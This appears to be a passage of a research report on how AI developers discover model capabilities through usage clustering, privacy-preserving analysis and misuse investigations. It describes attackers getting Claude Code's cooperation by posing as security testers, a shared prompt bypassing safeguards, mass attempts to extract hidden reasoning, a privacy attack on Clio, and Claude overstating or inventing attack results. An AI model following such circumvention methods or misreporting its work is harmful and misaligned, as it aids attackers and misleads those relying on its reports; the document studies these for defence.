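The minimum cluster size hides uncommon uses. Suppose an analyst has a sample of 250,000 chats and the minimum is 50. A use that occurs once in 5,000 chats would appear 50 times on average, but chance would leave it below the minimum almost half the time. To have a 95% chance of reaching the minimum, a use would have to occur about once in 4,000 chats. A use that occurs once in 100,000 chats would yield 2.5 examples on average.

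K-means would usually put those two or three chats into a larger cluster of roughly similar ones. If three of them land in a cluster of 500, Claude has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one among the 50 summaries it reads from inside the cluster. Even if it does, it has instructions to choose a name that fits most of the other summaries.

A larger sample would help. Five million chats would contain about 50 examples and cost only about $2,400 to process at the paper's prices. But European law may make so large a search hard to justify, and k-means would still have to put nearly all the examples in the same cluster for the use to be detected. The minimum also applies to accounts, so the search would miss a brilliant technique that a single user repeats 200 times. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies with outsiders. If it went from 50 to 500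 in the example, a use would have to occur about once in 500 chats to be detected.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it matters a lot. It can show that a technique has become popular, but by then users have probably discussed it in public.

### How much independence users give Claude Code

Analysing many conversations can also suggest that a model has abilities its users aren't using, without identifying them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled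 and people returned to work from the holidays.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more independence than users gave them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is weaker evidence of unused ability because Anthropic also released better models in those months.

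For comparison, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need, whereas Anthropic's 45 minutes is the time Claude worked, so the two aren't directly comparable. Claude may do five hours of human work in much less time. Turn length is also an awkward measure of ability, because a faster model would finish sooner and seem less independent.

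Users' habits also differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes these differences to people gradually learning to trust Claude and to step in only when necessary. But people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been bolder from the start.

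The study also covered 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API. One cluster involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic would surely want to know whether Claude can do this reliably, but it couldn't tell which actions in its sample were real and which were simulations or tests. It also can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so a harness like Cloudflare's, with about fifty agents working at once, would look like many unrelated requests, and Anthropic would miss the technique that made the agents effective.

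### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use its data to study their own questions: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. Each group received an analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied Claude Code sessions. Anthropic published the early results in August.

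The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received the resulting categories and their sizes without ever seeing the conversations. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But the samples left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers, so they missed much of the professional work where valuable discoveries seem most likely.

The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results link people's moods to Claude's behaviour. For instance, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

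METR asked the question closest to capabilities, which was how much time Claude Code saves. Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after. METR's preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. The calculation depends on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. METR found that such guesses correlated with known times from an earlier study of programmers, but they could still be consistently too high. That would affect an estimate of hours saved more than a comparison between models.

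Small changes in the wording of a question can distort the results. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude might label someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if a researcher asked which surprising ability Claude had shown in each chat, Claude would probably name one every time. The question would need an option for "nothing notable".

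These errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare the answers with the chats. Anthropic's researchers usually refine a question over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, a public collection of chats. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

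Even with a well-written question, the results are somewhat unstable, since two runs on the same chats produce different clusters. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so one cluster may combine unrelated activities. An outsider who sees a strange new cluster can't easily tell whether it reflects a new use or an accident of the method.

Anthropic altered or withheld categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. The outside groups therefore lost some of the clearest evidence of safeguard failures, but Anthropic still had it, because it normally passes aggregated data about violations to its safety team.

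### Whether fixed categories can reveal anything new

Other large studies start with a list of categories and have a model assign each chat to one of them. OpenAI did this in a 2025 study with the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, while a summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard mentions a sample of about 1.1 million. According to that summary, nobody on the research team saw the content of users' messages. The study left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who hadn't logged in, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

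The study sorted messages into 24 topics, such as tutoring, translation and programming. A fixed list makes months and countries easy to compare, and it can correct a developer's beliefs about known uses. Programming, for example, accounted for only about 4% of messages. But if ChatGPT became able to solve a new kind of mathematical problem, those chats would be counted together with all other mathematics.

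A new use is also unlikely to show up as growth in an existing category. Suppose a category contains 10,000 of a million chats, and a new use occurs once in 100,000 chats. The new use adds ten chats to the category, while chance alone would make the total vary by about 100 between samples.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) also used fixed lists of nine kinds of task and thirty subjects in a Microsoft study of Bing Copilot. They followed about 12,000 people through more than 800,000 chats between April and September 2024. Individuals changed their habits very little. The range of tasks and subjects they tried shrank by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their use. Overall usage did change, mainly because newcomers used Copilot differently from earlier users.

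If this holds for other models, a developer looking for new uses should pay attention to new users as well as loyal ones. The study also gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation for Claude Code's growing independence, because Copilot's most active users behaved differently from the others even early on. But the fixed lists may hide much experimentation, since a programmer who tries a new technique every day would still appear to be doing the same thing.

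Hicke and Tomlinson also tried to measure whether the model had completed each user's task, which would be very useful for finding capabilities. Two people labelling the same chats agreed only 62% of the time, and the classifier model agreed with them even less. Chats with no clear task, such as those where the user only said "Hi", caused many of the problems. Anyone counting successes in chat logs would therefore need to check the count carefully before treating it as evidence of an ability.

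They also found that WildChat represents ordinary use poorly. Near the end of the period they studied, requests to generate text made up 55% of tasks in WildChat but only about 12% in Copilot. Claude's users may differ from Copilot's, but such a large gap helps explain why questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's data.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) compared a fixed list of topics with free clustering. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and separately had software cluster each country's conversations.

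The clusters were more specific. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and advice on earning money online was among the top five in India and Pakistan. OpenAI's fixed list couldn't show which languages people were translating, but it did include translation, so the paper's claim that several of the clusters have no counterpart in the list is a little strong. The software produced only 36 to 53 topics per country, so an average topic covered around 2% of conversations. Topics of that size are specific enough to reveal a popular local use but far too broad to reveal a rare discovery.

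Because people had donated their chats, the researchers could check the labels by reading the conversations, which Anthropic's partners could not do. They found that only 35% of the conversations one classifier labeled as expressing feelings or reflections belonged in that category. The errors mostly occurred when people mentioned something personal while asking for practical help. Without the chats, the researchers might have reported far too much emotional use.

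Fixed categories are probably more useful for narrowing a search than for making discoveries. Suppose one chat in 100 is about chemistry, and one in 100,000 involves a particular new use of the model for chemistry. That use would appear in one of every 1,000 chemistry chats. A sample of 250,000 chemistry chats would then contain about 250 examples, compared with 2.5 in an equally large sample of all chats. That would be enough to form a cluster that a chemist might recognise as new. The developer would have to sort about 25 million chats to collect the chemistry sample, and it would need a reason to look at chemistry in the first place.

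## How private the aggregate results are

Summarising chats in bulk protects users only if nobody can trace the summaries back to a person. A developer that can show this can let more of its staff, outside researchers or even the public look through the results, and more people might then notice a discovery. But stronger protection removes more detail, including the detail that would reveal something new.

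### Clio's four layers

Clio has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each chat has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio drops any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts.
3. The model that names and describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model, the auditor, rates every description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

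Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. The auditor's scale runs from 1, for a text that could identify an individual, to 5, for one that could identify nobody. They consider a score of 3 acceptable, which means that the text might narrow the search to a few thousand people.

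The researchers tested the layers on 5,000 Claude chats. The auditor gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the original chats and about 1.5% of the summaries after the first layer. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. They also checked the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly.

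These results apply to research uses of Clio. When safety staff use it to investigate misuse, they work without the second and fourth layers and can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see the results of those investigations.

### Why the layers give no guarantee

Three of the four layers depend on a language model recognising private information. Suppose each misses 5% of private details. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same detail only once in 8,000 cases, but if they tend to miss the same kinds of detail, all three could miss the same 5%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated.

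The test on 5,000 chats can't rule out a shared blind spot, because a model did the scoring there too. If the auditor fails to flag a combination of facts as private, the test will count a description containing it as safe. The test also used ordinary chats, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately tried to make Clio reveal private information.

Tamkin and colleagues chose this approach because Clio writes free text, which makes it difficult to guarantee privacy mathematically. A guarantee would have to hold no matter what users typed or how badly the models followed their instructions.

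### The CLIOPATRA attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested what a deliberate attacker could do. The researchers built a copy of Clio from its published description, ran it on their own computers with four families of models, and attacked it. They mixed real chats from WildChat with 100 artificial ones in which someone asks about a patient's symptoms and mentions an earlier disease.

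The attacker wants to learn which of 47 possible diseases a patient has, and already knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom. They can add their own chats to the data, which influence how Clio groups and describes the patient's chat, and they can read the published descriptions. Someone who guessed from the known facts alone would be right 22% of the time.

In the most precise version, the attacker answers only when a description seems to contain the disease. When Alibaba's Qwen models ran Clio, the attacker answered for 65 of the 100 chats, and over 98% of those answers were right. When Clio ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote its instructions, the attacker answered for only 17 chats, all correctly.

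The attack gets harder as the number of chats grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked for 26 of the 100 targets among 1,000 chats, 8 among 10,000 and 2 among 100,000. Anthropic's research samples usually contain at least 250,000 chats. The drop is reassuring for the average user, but even among 100,000 chats the system failed to protect two of the targets from a well-informed attacker.

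Across the four families of models, the attacker extracted the disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditor flagged none of them as a privacy violation. It gave more than half a perfect 5, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender were common information. That is reasonable for each fact separately, but together the facts were enough to reveal the disease to someone who already knew some facts about the person. The test on 5,000 chats could not have revealed this kind of shared blind spot, since Claude's first summaries included the disease in 49% of cases even before any attack.

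Test results depend heavily on the attack used. Google researchers had earlier tried a simpler attack on their own imitation of Clio. Given two sets of results, only one of which included a certain medical chat, the attack identified the right set 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kairouz, who works at Google, was involved in both studies and in the rival system described below, so he has an interest in showing that Clio's approach is weak.

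### Anthropic's response and the Imperial College audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and described measures it was considering, such as better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In 2026 Anthropic had a laboratory at Imperial College London audit the results of its pilot with outside researchers. The auditors received the cluster descriptions, a document describing the attacks Anthropic wanted to guard against, and $1,000 in Claude credits. They had two weeks to identify users or find some other breach. According to Anthropic, the auditors found no breaches, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool because the description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording. This is one reason Anthropic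 plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster. It also plans to make descriptions less likely to copy such wording.

That change would make techniques harder to discover, because an analyst may rely on the name of a tool or the distinctive wording of a prompt to notice that users have found a new way of working.

The audit did not test an attack like CLIOPATRA, because the auditors worked only from finished results and couldn't add chats. Anthropic had considered an attack using planted chats and judged it "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample, form a large enough cluster and pass human review.

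Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design before it runs. Anthropic's document covers outsiders who plant chats and researchers who misuse a study's design, but not a researcher who plants chats. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that Anthropic has reported malicious users who run large numbers of automated conversations.

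Random sampling is probably a better defence than they allow. Suppose Anthropic samples 250,000 chats from a total of 100 million (the total is invented). An attacker would need to create about 20,000 chats to get 49 of them into the sample. The attacker may be able to afford that, but the target's own chat has only a one in 400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't raise it. If the target has 100 relevant chats, the chance that at least one is sampled rises to about 22%. So the objection is a sound criticism of the audit, but it doesn't show that anyone could reliably learn a particular person's secret from the pilot's results.

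### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what an organisation publishes. To achieve this, a program adds random noise to its calculations. Let M be the program, and let x and x′ be two sets of chats that are identical except that one contains an extra chat. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results E:

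Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the first part of the limit fails. Suppose a report that doesn't include your chat has a 10% chance of mentioning a certain disease. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including your chat can raise that chance to at most about 11%. With ε = 1, the limit is about 27%, and with ε = 5 it is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the chance in this case.

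The guarantee holds no matter how much an attacker already knows or which chats they add. It also holds after any later processing that doesn't use the original data again, so a language model can rewrite the published results without weakening the guarantee.

### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system from Google that produces summaries like Clio's with this guarantee. It turns chats into vectors much as Clio does, and then limits what any one chat can contribute:

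1. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, and the program assigns each chat to the nearest centre.
2. The program counts the chats in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
3. It samples chats from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
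4. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any chats or their summaries.

A model that chooses its keywords badly will produce a poor description, but it can't break the guarantee. The total budget is the sum of the budgets for the three steps that use the data:

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(keyword counts) + ε(cluster sizes)

If the developer builds the keyword list from the same private chats, that uses up some budget too. Liu and colleagues set aside 1 for this in their main tests, on top of the totals below. They ran Urania on a public set of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a version without privacy protection it also found:

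| Setting | Budget (clustering + keywords + sizes) | Topic overlap | Model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 0.907 | Not tested |
| Very low privacy | 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.078 | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest, so most of the topics were lost. Even the strictest setting allows one chat to make a result up to 55 times as likely, or 148 times if the keyword list's privacy budget is included.

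A language model asked to compare the summaries usually preferred Urania's. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because broad descriptions look more comprehensive, and that human readers might notice the missing detail. In one of their examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected version put the chat under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When a model scored the summaries separately, both kinds did poorly, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5.

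Urania resisted CLIOPATRA better than Clio did. With a budget of 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With a budget of 50, the range rose to 58% to 100%. Annamalai and colleagues chose these very weak settings for comparison and say such settings would probably protect users too little in practice.

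### Urania on real conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own chatbot. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They did not look at any prompt or picture, and they report a total privacy budget of at most 0.04, far stricter than the settings in the table.

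Sampling probably explains much of the difference. A chat that is unlikely to be sampled has little chance of affecting the result. If a program with a budget of 4 used a random sample of one in 1,000 chats, its effective budget would be only about 0.05. That sampling would also usually miss a technique that appears in only a few chats.

The study produced about 800 clusters with names such as "Visualizing Complex Organic Chemistry Structures and Reactions" and "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". These names are specific enough to show a product team what people use the model for. But the largest group, 375 clusters of social and viral images, includes only clusters that matched trends the researchers already knew from the press, social media and blogs. This suited their aim of describing known uses, but it excluded any social use that nobody had yet written about.

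### One conversation or one person

Urania's privacy guarantee covers a single conversation. A person with many conversations gets less protection, because each one can change the result a little. For someone with *m* conversations in the data, the privacy budget can grow from ε to *m* × ε. At ε = 0.04, a person with 100 conversations gets only as much protection as a person with one conversation gets at ε = 4. At ε = 4, ten conversations bring the total to 40, which provides no meaningful protection.

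*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes combining all of a user's contributions and then capping the total, so that the privacy guarantee is the same however many chats the person has. Under such a cap, an expert who uses a new technique 200 times may count for little more than someone who tried it once.

### Why privacy hides new techniques

A new technique usually begins with one user, so a rule that hides what one user did will also hide the technique. This follows from the inequality. Suppose a single chat contains the technique, and nothing else in the data could lead the system to describe it. The chance of publishing a description is zero without that chat, so it is at most δ with it, however much the software improves. Annamalai and colleagues set δ at one in 100,000 when they tested Urania.

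Each additional chat that uses the technique can multiply the chance that the system reports it by at most e^ε and add at most δ. With ε = 1 and the same δ, ten chats raise the chance to at most 13%. At least 13 chats must use the technique for any such system to be certain to report it, and real systems need many more.

Urania's noisy threshold shows how this works in practice. Suppose the technique forms a cluster of its own, containing one chat, and the threshold is T. With the kind of noise that Urania uses, the chance that the cluster passes is:

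P = e^(−ε(T − 1)) / (1 + e^(−ε))

Liu and colleagues used a budget of 1 for cluster sizes. At that budget, a cluster of one would pass a threshold of 5 about once in 75 attempts and a threshold of 10 about once in 11,000. Its chance of passing a threshold of 50 is about 4 in 10²², while a cluster of 55 would pass that threshold almost every time.

More noise wouldn't help the analyst. With a budget of 0.04 for cluster sizes, a cluster of one would pass a threshold of 50 about 7.2% of the time and an empty cluster 6.9% of the time, so an analyst who saw such a cluster would have almost no reason to think it contained anything. Even if the cluster passed, Urania probably couldn't describe the technique, because it can only use words on its list.

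Simple minimum sizes without noise have a similar drawback. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted artificial email addresses and other traceable text in 3,000 invented chats. When the cluster summaries quoted chats directly, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted text leaked some of it. Combining a minimum cluster size of 25 with software that removed such text stopped all the leaks. This was partly to be expected, because Mehta had set the software to look for the kinds of text he had planted.

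The minimum reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 hidden clusters held only about 7% of the chats, judging by how much of the planted text they contained, but small clusters are where an analyst would hope to find something new.

A developer could let a few employees search without a minimum size, as Anthropic does for safety investigations. Those employees could see rare techniques, but users would have to trust them and the company's access controls. In Europe, the company would also need a legal basis for the search. Alternatively, software could flag an unusual chat and ask the user for permission to show it to staff. If the user agreed, the developer would see the original prompt as well, though many users would probably ignore the request.

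### What redacted chats still reveal

Developers might also let staff or outside researchers read individual chats after removing names and other identifying details. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied how much such chats still reveal. They used complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also answered survey questions about themselves.

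People reveal a lot about themselves without stating who they are. In the full collection of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. Fewer than 2% of those messages stated the user's age, and even fewer stated the user's gender.

The researchers removed messages in which people directly described themselves, for instance as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. They then had Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, on a measure that counts both wrong guesses and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model guessed the country or gender correctly, it typically needed only the first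 5% of the person's messages.

The result for country may be less striking than it looks. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed named places and people, but in their methods section they describe using the name-detection software only for a separate count. If place names remained, many users' countries would have been easy to guess. Many Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

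The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who asked technical questions as men or as living in the West, and it classified only half of the women correctly. It also placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. So redaction leaves some people exposed and others open to false conclusions about who they are.

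Someone's country, gender and age group don't identify them on their own, but facts like these helped the CLIOPATRA attacker connect a disease with a patient. A developer can reduce the risk by showing reviewers single chats instead of whole histories. But a user may develop a technique over weeks of trial and error, and a reviewer who sees only one chat from that period may not recognise the technique.

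## Investigations of malicious users

Developers relax their privacy rules when they suspect someone is misusing a model. Investigators may then read whole conversations and identify the users, so they can notice a technique that only one person uses. Unlike bounty hunters, malicious users don't want the developer to know what they have found, so an investigation may be the only way to find out.

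### From a lead to a published report

The lead that starts an investigation often comes from a classifier, a program that checks requests for signs of danger. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that staff traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer later had it use more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

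Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. Anthropic also found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

Staff then review the suspicious accounts and look for others that belong to the same people, using clues such as shared internet addresses, websites and prompts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so anyone who looked at only one account would have greatly underestimated the operation. Investigations can also uncover much more than the initial lead suggested. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank with its own index of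 countries' "sovereignty".

Once they understand an operation, staff ban the accounts, warn victims, authorities or other companies where appropriate, and add what they learned to their detection software. The developer may also publish a report. A ban doesn't always keep a user out. The operator of the platform for researchers was using Claude again within days.

Investigators can follow one group's work for weeks, unlike ordinary usage analysis, which covers many people. Investigators also see failed attempts, which people who post their discoveries usually leave out. Anthropic found that an AI company trying to copy Claude's abilities had sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

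### Clio without its privacy limits

Clio also supplies leads. Because its safety runs have no minimum cluster size, they can reveal a technique that only one account uses, and authorised staff can trace that account. Safety runs also cover some traffic on Anthropic's API, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude, which suggests that a way around its safeguards had spread. Clio groups chats by meaning, so it caught some abuse that a search for matching text would have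 missed. Staff investigate before they ban anyone, because a suspicious cluster can include innocent users.

The researchers compared Claude's ratings with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which gives some idea of how reliable the classifiers' leads are. Across clusters, the average rating correlated with the share of chats flagged at r = 0.71, so the ratings account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. The classifiers flagged 60% of chats in a cluster of requests for extremely sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

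These figures describe whole clusters and don't measure how often the classifiers are right about a single chat. The researchers also treated Claude's ratings as correct, so a danger that both Claude and the classifiers missed would count as agreement. The classifiers wrongly flagged several clusters of programming questions, often related to security, so some leads about hacking will turn out to be ordinary work.

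### The extortion and espionage cases of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. The attacks took place within a month, according to OODA Loop, which quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein said that one person had done what might otherwise have required a team.

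The individual skills, such as writing code and sorting through files, were ordinary for a coding agent. But Anthropic had apparently not seen anyone combine them in crime on this scale, since it called the case "unprecedented". How independently Claude worked is less clear. Klein said Claude had carried out the operation "end-to-end", whereas Anthropic wrote three months later that people had remained "very much in the loop".

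Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its members got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing defences.

Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of Claude's requests that it did 80–90% of the tactical work. The share depends on how the work is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. By time alone, Claude's share would be 86–99%, but the person made the most important decision.

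Anthropic had expected models to develop such abilities, but was struck by how quickly attackers were using them at scale. The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and its own software mainly connected them to Claude, so the case revealed a powerful form of elicitation more than a new skill. It also showed that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. A test that only counts successful attacks would not measure this extra work.

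Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The company doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

### What investigators found in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among every type of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist ran the campaign for a month using access keys stolen from paying customers, which helped hide it among those customers' traffic.

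The activist also used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. Anthropic concludes that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique. This can be true even though the flaw was undocumented, since a new flaw may be of a familiar type. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the activist found the flaw, though the answer would affect an estimate of Claude's abilities.

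The case of a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates provides better evidence about capabilities. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment, even while its members were away. One automated workflow flagged more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month, and the group also obtained working attacks on several families of equipment. Anthropic doesn't say how long this went on before the company stepped in.

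According to Anthropic, the hacking cases involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos-class models, which it had restricted because of their hacking abilities. During Project Glasswing, Cloudflare found that other models in its harness usually stopped short of a working attack. The Chinese-speaking group's results suggest that a good harness and enough patience can sometimes overcome this limitation, although the group may have used newer models than Cloudflare did. This may be a real finding about the models' capabilities, but Anthropic doesn't compare the results with its own test scores, so readers can't tell whether it had underestimated these models.

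A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to rebuild the software until the products no longer recognised it. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had published a report in July on how this campaign delivered the software and stole data. Anthropic could also describe how the group had used a model to run much of the operation.

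In biology, Anthropic's tests seem to have been a good guide to what users could do with its models. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and planning, as it would have expected from these two models. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it. Anthropic doesn't assess how good the application was, so the case is better evidence of the model's speed than of its expertise.

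Companies can also learn what models can do by investigating attacks instead of accounts. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google may have prevented a mass attack by discovering the exploit first. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a mistaken assumption about trust that traditional automated tools might miss.

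Anthropic had shown a month earlier that Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws, but Google had not seen criminals use AI to do so before. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If Google was right, the developer of the model they used may have learned of the case only when Google published it.

### Why some reports find little that is new

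OpenAI has reported much less that was new. In October 2025, it said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities" (OpenAI, 2025). Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (Scripps News). In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while running. Anthropic published the espionage case the same month.

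The companies had different evidence. OpenAI described the accounts it had banned, while Google also looked at attacks that used other companies' models. They also mean different things by "new". Anthropic agrees that most of the methods are old, and measures what AI adds by its effect on an operation's speed, scale and depth. This approach is more useful for choosing safeguards, because a developer needs to know if a model lets one person do the work of a team, even if the team would have used the same methods.

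Some investigations reveal a lot about an operation but little about the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Because ChatGPT had refused, OpenAI did not learn how well the model could have planned such a campaign.

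People may also have done work that looks like the model's. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with some help from ChatGPT. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know who they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

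### What outsiders cannot check

After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is partly fair. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign gives no internet addresses or other traces that defenders could look for in their own records, but the 2026 report lists many for the hacking and propaganda cases. Such traces can help confirm that an attack took place, but outsiders would need the transcripts to judge how much of the work Claude did.

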